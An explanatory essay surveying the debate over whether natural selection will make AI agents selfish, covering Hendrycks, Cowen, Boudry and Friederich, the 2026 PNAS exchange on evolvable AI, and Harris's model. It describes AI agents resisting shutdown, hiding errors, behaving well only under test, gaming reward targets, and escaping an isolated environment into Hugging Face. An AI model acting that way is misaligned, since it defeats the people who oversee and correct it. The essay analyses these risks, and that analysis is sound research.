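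The mechanism has a weakness that larger fines don't affect. Having more options can't hurt an agent that chooses well, as long as nobody treats it differently for having them. But a bank would rather give account access to an agent that can't steal than to one that steals only when it can do so safely. If buyers could verify an agent's constraints, the constrained agent would get jobs that nobody would offer the unconstrained one, and being constrained might be the fitter trait.

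Hendrycks has reason to doubt that buyers could verify this. He points to Volkswagen, which installed software that reduced its cars' emissions during official tests and let them pollute freely the rest of the time. An agent that can tell when it is being tested could do the same. So the side-constraint argument is strong where outsiders can't see inside the agent and detection is rare, and weakens as inspection improves. It is therefore less general than the paper suggests, but the conditions it needs are common.

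### From delegation to loss of control

Selection for looser agents wouldn't matter much if people kept a close watch on them. Hendrycks imagines how they might stop. A company's AI writes targeted advertisements for a year, following detailed descriptions from the staff, and does it well. The company then finds it more efficient to ask for a new campaign based on what has worked before. As the goals become vaguer, the AI needs more freedom to pursue them, so the company lets it spend money, direct other AIs and decide who gets hired or dismissed. After months or years without needing to correct the AI, the company stops checking its work for efficiency's sake. Companies that refuse to go along lose business to those that do.

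Each step is reasonable for the company that takes it. But a year without visible errors is poor evidence about an agent whose main fault would be hiding its errors, and according to the side-constraint case, such agents will succeed.

The agents then speed the process up, as less control allows more selfishness, which reduces control further. Some persuade their supervisors that an accessible off-switch makes the system less reliable. Others become so deeply involved in power grids, finance or people's private lives that switching them off would be too disruptive. A few appeal to our compassion, and governments might respond by granting them rights. Eventually AIs design the next AIs, and the intentions of the original human designers stop mattering.

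Hendrycks expects this to happen quickly, because evolution depends on the number of generations rather than the number of years. He says AIs could modify their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour, so millions or billions of generations could pass within a human lifetime. The arithmetic is about right, since eighty years is roughly 700,000 hours, and a thousand changes an hour over that time makes 700 million.

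But most of those generations couldn't contribute to the selection his argument requires, because differences in success take time to appear. At a thousand changes an hour, each version lasts 3.6 seconds, which is too short to show whether it can survive a two-year lawsuit. Very fast evolution would favour whatever brings success within seconds, such as a higher score on an automatic test or an advantage over another AI. We therefore shouldn't expect millions of rounds of selection for skill at deceiving humans, but such fast evolution would still be worrying, because customers and courts are slow and would have little influence on it.

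The most extreme outcome Hendrycks describes is what he calls "fitness convergence". If AIs can edit their own values, some might choose to value their own spread above everything else, and they would outcompete those that still cared about other things. Bostrom had feared something similar for uploaded minds. One objection is that an AI would judge such an edit by the values it already has, and would usually reject it. An AI that cares about paperclips, for example, wouldn't want to stop caring about them. Hendrycks could reply that only a few AIs need to make the edit, by accident or otherwise, because they would then outcompete the rest.

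### Why evolved kindness may not help us

Natural selection has also produced plenty of generosity. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for neighbours that failed to feed that night, and worker ants give up having offspring. Hendrycks considers whether selection would make AIs cooperative too, and argues that each of the main mechanisms biologists use to explain such behaviour would either fail between AIs and humans or make matters worse.

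**Reciprocity.** Animals and people help those who may help them in return, and they also help because it earns them a good reputation. This works even for selfish individuals, but only while each side has something to offer. Hendrycks expects AIs about as capable as we are to find cooperation with us worthwhile, but he expects far more capable AIs to find it pointless. He notes that people rarely form partnerships with ravens. AIs could still reciprocate among themselves and leave us out.

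He considers what humans can do but gives little attention to what they own. An AI that needs electricity and hardware has a reason to deal with the people who own them, even if those people are slow and forgetful. But that reason lasts only as long as AIs respect property, so it can't be what makes them respect it.

**Kin selection.** A gene for helping relatives can spread because the relatives are likely to carry it too. The biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the condition for this:

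r × B > C

Here C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the relative and r is how closely they are related. Full siblings have an r of one half, so selection favours helping a sibling if the benefit is more than twice the cost. When r is close to zero, no realistic benefit is large enough. The paper states this rule backwards, requiring the ratio of cost to benefit to be greater than relatedness, but its conclusion follows from the correct version. Hendrycks says that we are more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we wouldn't want AIs to treat us as we treat cows. AIs would be much more closely related to each other than to us, so kin selection would make them favour their own kind.

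**Group selection.** Darwin suggested that a tribe whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for each other would beat other tribes. If this applied to teams of humans and AIs, selection might favour AIs that are loyal to their human teammates. But a mixed team would have to outperform a team made up only of AIs, and Hendrycks doubts that it would once humans have nothing to contribute. Loyalty within groups also tends to come with hostility between them, as in chimpanzees, which cooperate with their own troop but attack others mercilessly.

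**Morality and reason.** Intelligent AIs might work out what is right and then do it. For this to keep us safe, Hendrycks says, moral claims must be true or false in a way that reason can discover, the true ones must be good for humans, and AIs must choose to act on them. He doubts all three and concentrates on the second. A utilitarian AI, which tried to maximize total pleasure, might conclude that humans take up space and energy that happier machines could use. An AI that followed Immanuel Kant might refuse to kill or lie to us but not care whether our lives went well. An AI that followed John Rawls would choose the rules of society as if it did not know what position it would have in it. But it might not consider that it could be a human, just as people who try this exercise rarely consider that they could be a cow.

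The discussion of reciprocity matters most, because economists rely on this mechanism. Hendrycks doesn't deny that trade and reputation would keep AIs cooperative for some period. He claims that the cooperation wouldn't last, but doesn't estimate how long it would continue.

### Three kinds of remedy

Hendrycks doesn't think any single measure would be enough, so he recommends using several with different weaknesses.

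Some proposed safeguards concern *objectives*, the goals and rewards that developers use to train AIs. These often go wrong. An AI that earned points for hitting targets in a boat-racing game learned to circle the same three targets, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race. Even an AI that did what we asked could harm us by making us helpless or isolated. Hendrycks suggests a "moral parliament", in which an AI simulates a debate between delegates for different moral theories and follows the outcome. If people thought utilitarianism had a 40% chance of being correct, it would get 40% of the delegates. The hope is that delegates with different priorities would strike bargains that no single theory would produce, for example to leave humans alive and also make them happy.

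Others concern *internal safety*. Developers could add an artificial conscience, a separate component that blocks immoral actions before the agent takes them, or build tools that examine a neural network for signs of deception. Making AIs honest would also help, but he warns that selection might then favour AIs that deceive themselves, because an AI that sincerely believed its dangerous plan was safe would pass any test of honesty.

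The remaining remedies are *institutions*. Governments could regulate AI as strictly as aviation, where deaths on US commercial flights fell by 95% in twenty years. AIs could also band together against any AI that tried to dominate the others. Hendrycks calls such an alliance a Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. This is close to Hanson's idea that fear of one another would restrain AIs, except that Hendrycks thinks people have to help build the alliance. It would fail if one AI became stronger than all the rest combined, and it would be a disaster if the members colluded against us.

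By the paper's own reasoning, the technical remedies depend on the institutions. A company that gives its agents a conscience limits their options, and should lose to one that doesn't, unless something forces both to do it. Hendrycks seems to accept this, since he concludes by asking companies and countries for unprecedented cooperation "to extinguish competitive pressures", a far larger request than more safety research. He also advises against giving AIs rights for the next several decades, since this would limit our ability to decide which of them survive, and against building AIs that can suffer or would deserve rights. Hanson thinks that we would lose little by freeing AIs and that enslaving them could make them resent us, so he would probably consider it dangerous to withhold rights.

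### Later versions

*The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (Hendrycks, 2023), published in TIME on 31 May 2023, gives a shorter version of the argument. In it, a chief executive lets an AI assistant draft emails, then run the inbox, then buy things, and ends up with little more than a title. Hendrycks also cites social media recommendation algorithms. The more addictive ones keep users watching longer, so platforms keep and refine them, and platforms that refuse to use them lose out. This is one of his better examples, because the selection has already happened and users did the choosing.

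*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) also makes the argument, in a chapter on races between companies and between countries. It claims that humans have only "nominal" influence over which AIs succeed. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a capped-profit structure in 2019 because it needed capital to keep up with richer rivals. Some of its safety-minded staff left to found Anthropic, which first concentrated on safety research and later came to believe that it had to sell products too. This history shows that competition can change what a company does, but not that the company's AIs become more selfish as a result, which the argument requires.

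The survey's policy suggestions include safety regulation, human oversight of important decisions and international agreements. Hendrycks and colleagues add that direct public control of general-purpose AI may eventually be necessary, perhaps through a joint international project like the physics laboratory CERN. This would resemble the OpenMind story, except that governments would be in charge.

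In slides for a course on machine-learning safety, Hendrycks (2024) kept the same two premises and wrote that some misalignment is inevitable under natural selection. His emphasis has since changed. In *Eigenism*, Hendrycks (2026) proposes an ethical theory for AIs and humans in which an agent cares about others in proportion to how much of its own identity they carry. An outcome's value to an agent is the sum of c × w over everyone affected, where w is an individual's wellbeing and c is their connectedness to the agent. Two individuals are strongly connected if they share information that few others have, such as memories of working together.

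In 2023 he wrote that we are too different from AIs for kinship to protect us. In *Eigenism* he suggests that developers could deliberately create something like kinship by giving AIs long and distinctive shared histories with particular people. An AI would then have a selfish reason to want those people to flourish. He also predicts that highly capable AIs will naturally come to care about connected wellbeing. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier prediction that competition would drive AIs to care only about fitness.

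It isn't clear that the new proposal answers the old argument. In the simplest version of the formula, everyone who holds a piece of information shares the credit for it equally. Suppose an AI's identity consists of ten equally important pieces, and it shares one of them with a single human friend. The friend's connectedness is half of one tenth, or 5%. If the AI then spreads until there are a thousand identical copies, 1,001 individuals hold that piece, and the friend's connectedness falls to about 0.01%. Selection favours AIs that copy themselves, and this copying weakens the tie that was supposed to protect us. Copies that later developed separately might form new ties with other people, but they would have to compete with AIs that spent no effort on such ties.

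*Eigenism* may work better as advice on which AIs to build than as a forecast of which will win. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) uses it this way, recommending the theory as a balance between wellbeing and fitness and criticising "accelerationists" in the AI industry who would let fitter machines replace us.

### Cowen's reply

The economist Tyler Cowen replied to the original paper in April 2023 with *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He called Hendrycks a serious person but said he didn't understand why Hendrycks found his own argument so convincing.

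His main complaint was that there was no model. Evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models, and he thought one should be built for AI before anyone reached such extreme conclusions. This objection applies to the step that joins the two premises. Even if selection occurs, and even if it often produces selfishness in nature, we would need a model or good data to know whether the advantage of selfish AIs would be larger than the penalties that buyers and courts impose on them. Hendrycks mentions the Price equation, but it is an identity, so it can't show which is larger.

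Cowen was right to ask for a model, but Hanson's reassuring essay doesn't contain one either. Researchers have since begun to supply them, including Harris's model of AIs that design their successors. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models when selection would favour AI behaviour that benefits humans. Even when both sides gain from such behaviour, selection favours it only if the AIs that practise it gain an advantage over those that don't. In this model, selection can favour a mixture of aligned and self-directed behaviour when the mixture grows faster in the long run than either would alone. This outcome is milder than the one Hendrycks predicted, but it still leaves some AIs pursuing their own ends.

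Cowen also attacked the paper's examples of incentives that backfire. In one, a dog in Paris got a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine and began pushing children in. In the other, people in colonial Delhi bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones, a story Cowen thinks is probably false. He is right that these stories are poor evidence, but the boat-racing AI is a real example of the same problem.

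He then asked how Hendrycks could justify a probability of doom above 80%. The paper says that selfish AIs are likely and could be catastrophic, but it gives no probability of doom and no way to calculate one. The criticism is therefore fair to Hendrycks's public estimate but doesn't affect the paper's argument.

Cowen's point about contracts is more interesting. Economists have studied how to pay an agent whose work the business's owner can't fully observe. If the agent doesn't mind risk, it can pay the owner a fixed fee and keep everything the business earns beyond that, so it has no reason to slack off. An agent that dislikes risk will want a safer arrangement and work less hard, but Cowen says it will still do a fair amount of work in many cases. If AIs did no work at all, people might stop investing in them.

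Contracts like these are designed for selfish agents, since a perfect altruist wouldn't need one. The objection is therefore to the claim that selfish AIs would be a catastrophe, not to the premise that AIs will be selfish. But the fixed-fee contract works only if the agent can cover its losses, and an AI without property can't. If we let AIs build up property to solve this, we move towards the future Hanson described, in which they may own most of the wealth. A contract also protects only the people who sign it, and an agent may serve its owner very well by breaking the law without getting caught. Hendrycks would say that contracts are a form of reciprocity, which lasts only while we have something to offer. Cowen partly agrees, saying that contracts would work "at least for some while".

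Cowen accepts that selection will shape AI but disputes that it must lead to selfishness. His most damaging point is that people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to its predecessor, so AIs will evolve to please us, at least for a time. He says that he doesn't look for ruthless employees or research assistants, and that how much ruthlessness people will want in their AIs depends on the context.

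Hendrycks can answer part of this from his own text. An AI can please people by only appearing useful, and he predicts that people will reward AIs for telling them what they want to hear. One reason to avoid ruthless employees is that they might turn on us, but many employers would hire an agent that was ruthless only towards competitors and regulators.

He can't show from the text that these cases would outnumber the ordinary ones, in which pleasing the customer means doing the job properly. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) sides with Cowen and goes further, arguing that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive and sycophantic, the opposite of selfish, and that the real danger is AI that confirms people's unrealistic beliefs. Hendrycks expects the same flattery but counts it among the traits that could help an AI spread at our expense. Where this flattery leads depends on how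 long people keep choosing among AIs and how well they choose. Boudry and Friederich built a longer reply on this point in *The Selfish Machine*, arguing that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian and that Hendrycks's argument isn't compelling as it stands.

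## Whether selection by people produces selfish AIs

In *The Selfish Machine* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets the three conditions for natural selection, but argue that this tells us very little about what the AIs will be like. They see no reason to expect selfish AIs by default as long as people with some foresight choose which ones to keep.

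*The Selfish Machine* answers only the evolutionary argument. Many writers on AI risk rely instead on "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would try to stay switched on and gather resources, because both would help it achieve that goal. Boudry's Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Boudry considers that argument weak, but he and Friederich don't try to refute it in *The Selfish Machine*. So an AI could still seek power for Russell's reason, even if they are right about selection.

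### More and less Darwinian populations

Boudry and Friederich take their framework from Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), which treats Lewontin's conditions as a bare minimum. Godfrey-Smith places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions are the features that make a population more or less typical of Darwinian evolution. These include how faithfully offspring copy their parents, how far success depends on an individual's own characteristics instead of luck, and how smooth the fitness landscape is. In a smooth landscape, a small change to a design has a small effect on its fitness, so a lineage can improve step by step.

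Most animals and plants are typical cases. Empires are marginal, because they grow at different rates but don't have clear offspring. Most computer viruses are marginal too, because they copy themselves without mutating. A population's place in this space matters because complicated adaptations usually need a long series of small improvements, each lasting long enough for the next to build on it.

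AI looks like a marginal case of natural selection in several ways. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks doesn't say whether AI's mutations would be copying errors or deliberate changes by designers. Engineers can also replace a whole design at once, whereas evolution has to modify what already exists. Animals inherit their genes from their parents, but AI developers borrow from rivals and from old systems of all kinds. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection weakens when lines of descent become this tangled.

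The point about borrowing is the weakest. Bacteria also swap genes between unrelated lineages, which helps them acquire antibiotic resistance. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* suggests that AI could do something similar, with a language model predicting which functions it needs to survive and then finding code that provides them. Borrowing makes ancestry harder to trace, but it can spread a successful trait faster than descent alone. If one developer's model had a trick for passing safety tests, unrelated models could pick it up. A population can therefore be a poor example of Darwinian evolution and still change quickly in a bad direction.

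Boudry and Friederich put most weight on foresight, which engineers use to decide which changes to try and which results to keep. Deciding what to keep matters more, because even random changes will produce what engineers want if they select carefully enough.

### Bred and feral selection

The philosophers borrow a test from biology, where an animal counts as domesticated if people control its reproduction. Selection among AIs is breeding if people decide which ones to copy, and feral if the AIs copy themselves without human permission. The boundary isn't sharp. Most house cats choose their own mates, for instance, so biologists often call them only partly domesticated.

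Dog owners have tended to kill dogs that attack people, or at least to stop them from breeding. This selection meets all of Lewontin's conditions, but many of the resulting breeds are meek and obedient.

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. When he argues that selection among AIs is certain, he uses Lewontin's broad definition, which includes breeding. When he argues that selection produces selfishness, his evidence comes mainly from wild animals such as lions and cuckoos. In an appendix, he even likens dangerous AI agents to an invasive species. This is the philosophers' best point, because the selection he argues is certain need not be the kind that produces selfishness. However, it doesn't apply to his example of the agent told not to get caught, in which human buyers do the choosing and the less scrupulous agent still wins.

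For now, AI development resembles animal breeding because people choose which traits to keep. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making altered copies of itself. Boudry adds in Human Progress that companies rush to correct chatbots that encourage suicide or try to talk users into leaving their spouses. But Boudry and Friederich warn that a domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could likewise breed dangerous AIs by keeping only the most lethal ones.

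Boudry and Friederich's clearest example of feral selection comes from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined a walled park where millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners use it to make more of themselves. They agree with Hendrycks that many generations of this would probably produce machines that seek dominance and resist being switched off. They can't rule out that somebody might start such a contest deliberately, or that AIs might escape into one by accident.

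Much AI development may lie between the dog breeder and the robot park. Darwin described such a middle case, which he called unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like best without planning to change the breed. A manager who keeps whichever agent has the best quarterly figures selects this way, with some foresight about next quarter's profits and very little about the population of AIs. Boudry and Friederich's reassurance is strongest for deliberate breeding and weakens as the selectors pay less attention.

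### What counts as selfish

Hendrycks calls any behaviour that spreads an AI's own information "selfish", but Boudry and Friederich reserve the word for an AI whose unconditional goals include its own survival, and perhaps its reproduction, whatever its designers want. Such an AI would need what safety researchers call situational awareness, an understanding of what it is, how people trained it and how it affects the world.

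A third use of the word comes from the biologist Richard Dawkins, who called genes selfish because they behave as if they were trying to make more copies of themselves. He meant this as a metaphor, and animals with selfish genes can be generous. In some hard cases, something is selfish in one of the three senses but not in another.

People have kept and improved the chess engines that win the most games, so winning spreads an engine's code at the expense of weaker engines. That could make an engine selfish by Hendrycks's definition, but it doesn't know that it exists, and its goal ends with the game. Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that engines now far surpass the best grandmasters and are no harder to control than before. This shows that skill doesn't automatically bring a will to survive. Chess engines are weaker evidence about AI agents that can write software and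 know that they run on a server, because a chess engine couldn't resist being switched off even if it wanted to.

Boudry argues that it adds nothing to say poodle genes manipulate us by producing irresistible fluffy coats, since we already know that people chose the fluffy dogs and why. But a poodle does want to live, because breeders could make it gentle without removing the survival instinct it inherited from wolves. AIs have no wild ancestors, which partly favours Boudry. However, language models learn from the writing of humans, who do have wild ancestors, and he accepts that the models can pick up human patterns of deceit this way.

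In an April 2026 paper, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels asked "who was controlling whom" when people bred beets for more sugar or cannabis for a stronger drug. The beet has no goals, but farmers planted a great deal of it because it was sweet, which may have harmed people who ate too much sugar. Boudry sees this only as a familiar problem of addiction, for which humans are responsible. That seems right about the beet, but it also means that people can breed something harmful to people even when nothing selfish is involved.

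A company could harm its users by breeding chatbots that keep them talking. Boudry compares such products to cigarettes, which tobacco companies made as addictive as they could for profit. A chatbot company could make its product addictive without intending to, by keeping whichever version held people's attention longest. If users stayed longer when the chatbot begged them not to leave, later versions would beg more, and the chatbot would appear to care about its own survival without having any such goal. The company should be able to train the begging away once it stops rewarding long conversations, whereas an AI that really valued its survival might try to get round the training.

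Hendrycks counts an AI that takes over somebody's job as selfish, but by Boudry and Friederich's definition it isn't, because the AI needn't care whether it survives. The employer chose it and can cancel the contract.

Hendrycks's definition can be stretched to cover all five cases. The philosophers' definition covers none of the four that lack animal-like minds, and it covers the poodle only in a sense that doesn't worry anybody. To judge whether people are in control, it helps to ask what would happen if they changed their minds. Farmers can stop planting beets, but an AI that copies itself doesn't need anyone's help to spread. The employer is a harder case because it could cancel its contract in principle, but might go bankrupt if its competitors kept theirs.

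Selfishness may be the wrong thing to look for, as Ramsey and Tao suggest in the title of their 2026 paper in *Philosophy of Science*, *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*. Pilgrim and colleagues list them among those who warn that AI may begin to evolve in uncontrolled ways. The beet and the chatbot show how harm can arise without a selfish machine. *Instrumental succession* (2026) holds that AIs lack the drive to reproduce that evolution gave humans. The paper is about a gradual transfer of agency from people to AI, which wouldn't require AIs to have that drive.

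### What breeders can't see

Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that competition could force companies to breed AIs that nobody wants. They answer with examples from the history of dangerous technologies. Airlines compete partly on safety. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious lapses in the airline's security, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards.

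They admit that AI differs from nuclear reactors and aeroplanes. Nuclear engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, such as losing its coolant, while a general-purpose AI could go wrong in ways nobody has listed. Engineers also understand how an aeroplane works, but much of what happens inside a neural network is unclear to them.

The philosophers reply that opacity is nothing new. For thousands of years, breeders produced tame animals without knowing how heredity worked at the molecular level. They sometimes got nasty surprises, such as poisonous potato varieties, but their ignorance didn't make their crops selfish. That is true, but a poisonous potato is just as poisonous when people test it, whereas an AI might behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

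Boudry and Friederich think the usual story about deceptive AI is nearly circular. An AI that hides its selfishness to avoid being weeded out must already be selfish, so the story can't explain where the selfishness came from. A Darwinian explanation would require AIs to become gradually more selfish over many generations without their designers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect this.

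The charge of circularity is too strong. Selection needs only some initial variation, which needn't involve a motive. Suppose some versions of an agent happen to behave a little better in tests than in use. If developers keep the versions with the best test results, this gap can widen. Eicher (2026) models a related process in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*. Each belief in his simulated populations has an alignment signal (how well it does on a test) and a true value (its actual effect). Repeated testing can make deceptive beliefs spread until every member of a population has them.

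The Price equation shows that if test scores alone decide which AIs developers copy, selection changes good behaviour outside the test only as far as that behaviour correlates with high scores. Breeding works well when the two are closely linked, but when the link is weak, scores can improve steadily while little else does. Darwin noticed this limitation in 1859, when he wrote that man can act "only on external and visible characters", while nature can act on every internal organ.

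### The 2026 dispute over evolvable AI

Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels founded an AI laboratory in Brussels, and Szathmáry is known for his work on "major transitions" in evolution, such as the change from single-celled to many-celled organisms. Their April paper appeared in Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS). Its abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. The paper distinguishes "breeder" from "ecosystem" scenarios, which correspond to bred and feral selection.

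One of the authors' examples was Tierra, a program in which pieces of computer code copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Nobody chose which traits to favour, yet parasites evolved, and then parasites that lived off those parasites. Tierra ran safely inside a closed system, and its organisms were far simpler than a modern AI. The three authors concluded that evolving AI could become dangerous well before it reached human-level intelligence.

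#### Whether AI is close to going feral

The April paper argued that some advanced methods of AI development were moving towards the ecosystem scenario. Its main example was the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that breeds programs for writing software. It picks a program from its archive, has a language model write an altered version, and tests whether the new version can do something useful and interesting. Because the programs write code, they can also become better at improving themselves.

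In July, Boudry published a letter in PNAS condensing the arguments of *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. He pointed out that the Darwin Gödel Machine scores its programs on two collections of programming problems, SWE-bench and Polyglot. None of the programs reproduces in the wild, and success on these tests, which people chose, largely determines which ones have offspring.

He is right that this is breeding, but people don't check each new program. They choose the tests in advance and the machine applies them automatically. If a program found a way to raise its score without writing better software, the machine would breed from it until someone noticed. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry have a stronger case if they mean that people's control is becoming less direct than if they mean that it has already ended.

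They also objected that Boudry and Friederich imagine a single authority in control. Once a developer releases a model's weights to the public, anyone can copy and modify the model. The developer may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for engagement, a spammer for getting past filters, and a hostile state for skill at attacking.

Boudry answered that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced the crops and dog breeds of the Middle Ages, often without much of a plan. He thinks people's varied tastes even make it less likely that AIs will all end up with the same selfish character, just as varied tastes in dogs produced both lapdogs and hounds.

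This is a good reason to doubt that every AI will become selfish, but one successful line of bad ones might do serious damage. Breeders with different purposes can also want the same traits. For example, a thief, a spy and a spammer would each like an agent that is hard to trace and shut down.

#### Breeding for intelligence

Farmers select animals for traits such as milk quality, which do not affect who is in charge. The April paper warned that AI is different because people select it for cognitive ability, and our advantage in cognitive ability lets us control other species. Selecting for more intelligent AIs would close "the very gap that enables human control".

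Boudry replied with the example of chess engines and denied that greater intelligence brings a desire to dominate. But his opponents were talking about ability. A cow stays in its field partly because it is placid and partly because it can't work out how to open the gate. If we bred cows for intelligence until they could open it, they might remain just as placid, but only their temperament would keep them in the field. Even if Boudry is right about what AIs want, that doesn't remove the danger that the April paper described.

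Boudry later extended his argument in a second essay, *What Does AI Want?* The essay distinguishes the lasting drives of evolved creatures, which are tied to a sense of self, from the narrow targets that people give to machines. He writes that a language model left alone would sit there until the end of time. He argues that apparent deception in these models is imitation of human texts, because a deployed model's future spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

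That last claim doesn't fit well with his own account of breeding. If developers keep the models that do well in evaluations and retrain the ones they catch misbehaving, a model that successfully misleads its evaluators is more likely to be kept and copied. The model doesn't have to intend to deceive, as Boudry himself says about moths whose wings mimic something else. He can still argue that developers catch most deception, so that it reduces a model's chances of being kept more than it improves them.

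Two readers of the essay brought up an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The agents were working on a task, so the incident isn't evidence that they had evolved a drive to survive. But it shows that agents can break out of confinement without such a drive, and that the description of AI as a machine that waits for input fits chatbots better than agents.

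#### If AIs did escape

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued that trying to wipe out feral AIs could make the survivors harder to kill, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose, for example, that a million copies of an AI are loose and 100 of them can hide from the software that hunts them. Each sweep removes 99% of the ordinary copies and half of the resistant ones. If no copies are added between sweeps, about 12 resistant copies and one ordinary copy would remain after three sweeps.

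| | Ordinary copies | Resistant copies | Resistant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 999,900 | 100 | 0.01% |
| After one sweep | 9,999 | 50 | 0.5% |
| After two sweeps | 100 | 25 | 20% |
| After three sweeps | 1 | 12 or 13 | over 90% |

Only about a dozen of the million copies remain. If those multiply back to a million, the next sweep will remove little more than half of them, even though the defenders now appear to have won.

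Boudry accepts this reasoning and expects that feral AIs would be very hard to eliminate completely. He denies that their survival would mean the end of the world, since the defenders can change their methods too. Makers of computer viruses and antivirus software have been adapting to each other for decades without a true catastrophe. In nature, parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely eat all their prey. He expects that people would use docile AIs to hunt down the feral ones.

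These comparisons are only partly reassuring. A parasite can kill a large part of a population without wiping it out, and most people would call that a catastrophe. The antivirus industry has also relied on human experts being cleverer than the viruses. Boudry acknowledges that early humans drove several species of large animals to extinction, but replies that those animals were dumb, whereas feral AIs would have to compete with AIs on our side. His optimism therefore depends on the tame AIs remaining loyal and roughly as capable as the escaped ones.

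#### Precaution and testing

In *Reply to Boudry*, published on 2 July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appealed to the precautionary principle. They wrote that when experts disagree and the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. They also cited tests that have found AI models able to copy themselves. They acknowledged that this ability didn't come from evolution, but said it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible.

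Müller and colleagues made their strongest argument about breeding itself. As AIs become more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour, and behavioural tests are bad at finding rare disasters. If an AI fails catastrophically once in a million tasks, testers who try 100,000 tasks have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give it 100 million tasks a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. Müller and colleagues added that more useful systems are harder for people to control, which makes the problem worse.

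In his second essay, Boudry granted that selecting by behaviour carries risks, but repeated that breeders had always worked that way. This adequately answers the worry that breeding produces selfishness, but not the point about rare failures, which could be disastrous even in an AI with no selfish tendencies. An unexpectedly aggressive dog can bite a few people before its owner acts, while an AI with an undiscovered fault may be running in thousands of companies at once.

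He was more convincing about the precautionary principle. Refusing a technology can also do harm, and he blames excessive caution for deaths from air pollution in countries that avoided nuclear power and for blindness in countries that kept out a genetically modified rice rich in vitamin A. He allows that a narrower rule against catastrophic and irreversible risks may be sensible. How much caution is worthwhile depends on the measure proposed. Society would lose little from a ban on releasing AIs that replicate themselves, since few useful products need to do so. But according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, the three authors call for absolute, centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems. That might sacrifice much larger benefits.

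### What the two sides grant

Boudry supports the ban on releasing self-replicating agents and thinks somebody will probably release one eventually, by accident or on purpose. He and the three authors agree that AIs can evolve without biology, that breeding is very different from feral selection, and that feral AIs would be dangerous and hard to remove. They disagree about how close we are to having feral AIs and how bad that would be.

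Regulators would need to recognise when a system was crossing from one regime to the other. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, another letter in PNAS, find the distinction useful but object that nobody can enforce it without measurable limits. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine both the model and the whole system around it. This would help with the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, because a test of one program's abilities would not show that the system varies its programs and passes on their traits automatically, while people set the standard of success.

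AIs might also choose which AIs to build next, a possibility that fits neither category well. Boudry and Friederich point out that such AIs would have foresight, so their evolution would be no more blind than breeding by humans. They suggest that natural selection may matter less as intelligence grows, because a superintelligent AI would be unlikely to leave its own development to trial and error. But blindness is only one reason to worry about feral selection. Dogs are gentle towards people because people chose which dogs to breed, and an AI that chose its own successors would have no need to prefer gentle ones unless it already cared about us.

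## A mathematical model of AIs that design their successors

Cowen complained that Hendrycks had no formal model. Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, has since built one for a case that fits neither bred nor feral selection well. In his model, AIs write the next generation of AIs, and people decide which of them get computing power.

### A tree of programs

Biologists often picture evolution as a walk across a landscape in which height stands for fitness. Each mutation is a small random step, and a later mutation can undo it. Selection pushes the population uphill and mutation scatters it, until the two balance. The population can settle on a broad plateau even when a taller, narrower peak exists, because mutations soon carry offspring off the peak but leave most of those on the plateau able to survive. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this.

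An AI that designs its successor could change almost everything in one generation, and the changes would be far from random. Its descendants would also be very unlikely to return to an earlier program, because the number of programs that could fit into a terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits. Harris therefore replaces the landscape with a tree that branches forever. Each point on the tree is a program, and the branches from it lead to the successors it might write.

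A program's fitness is the amount of computing power that people give to its descendants. They might base this on a test score, or on their impression after talking to the AI.

In symbols, let y_m be the amount of program m now running, f_m its fitness, and Q_nm the probability that m writes program n. Each program on the tree has only one parent, so the amount of n in the next generation is

y_n = Q_nm × f_m × y_m

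For example, 10 units of a program with fitness 3 have 30 units of descendants. If the program writes one successor 80% of the time and another 20%, there will be 24 units of the first and 6 of the second. People set the fitnesses f and the programs determine the successor probabilities Q, so in terms of the Price equation, people control selection and the programs control transmission.

### Which line wins

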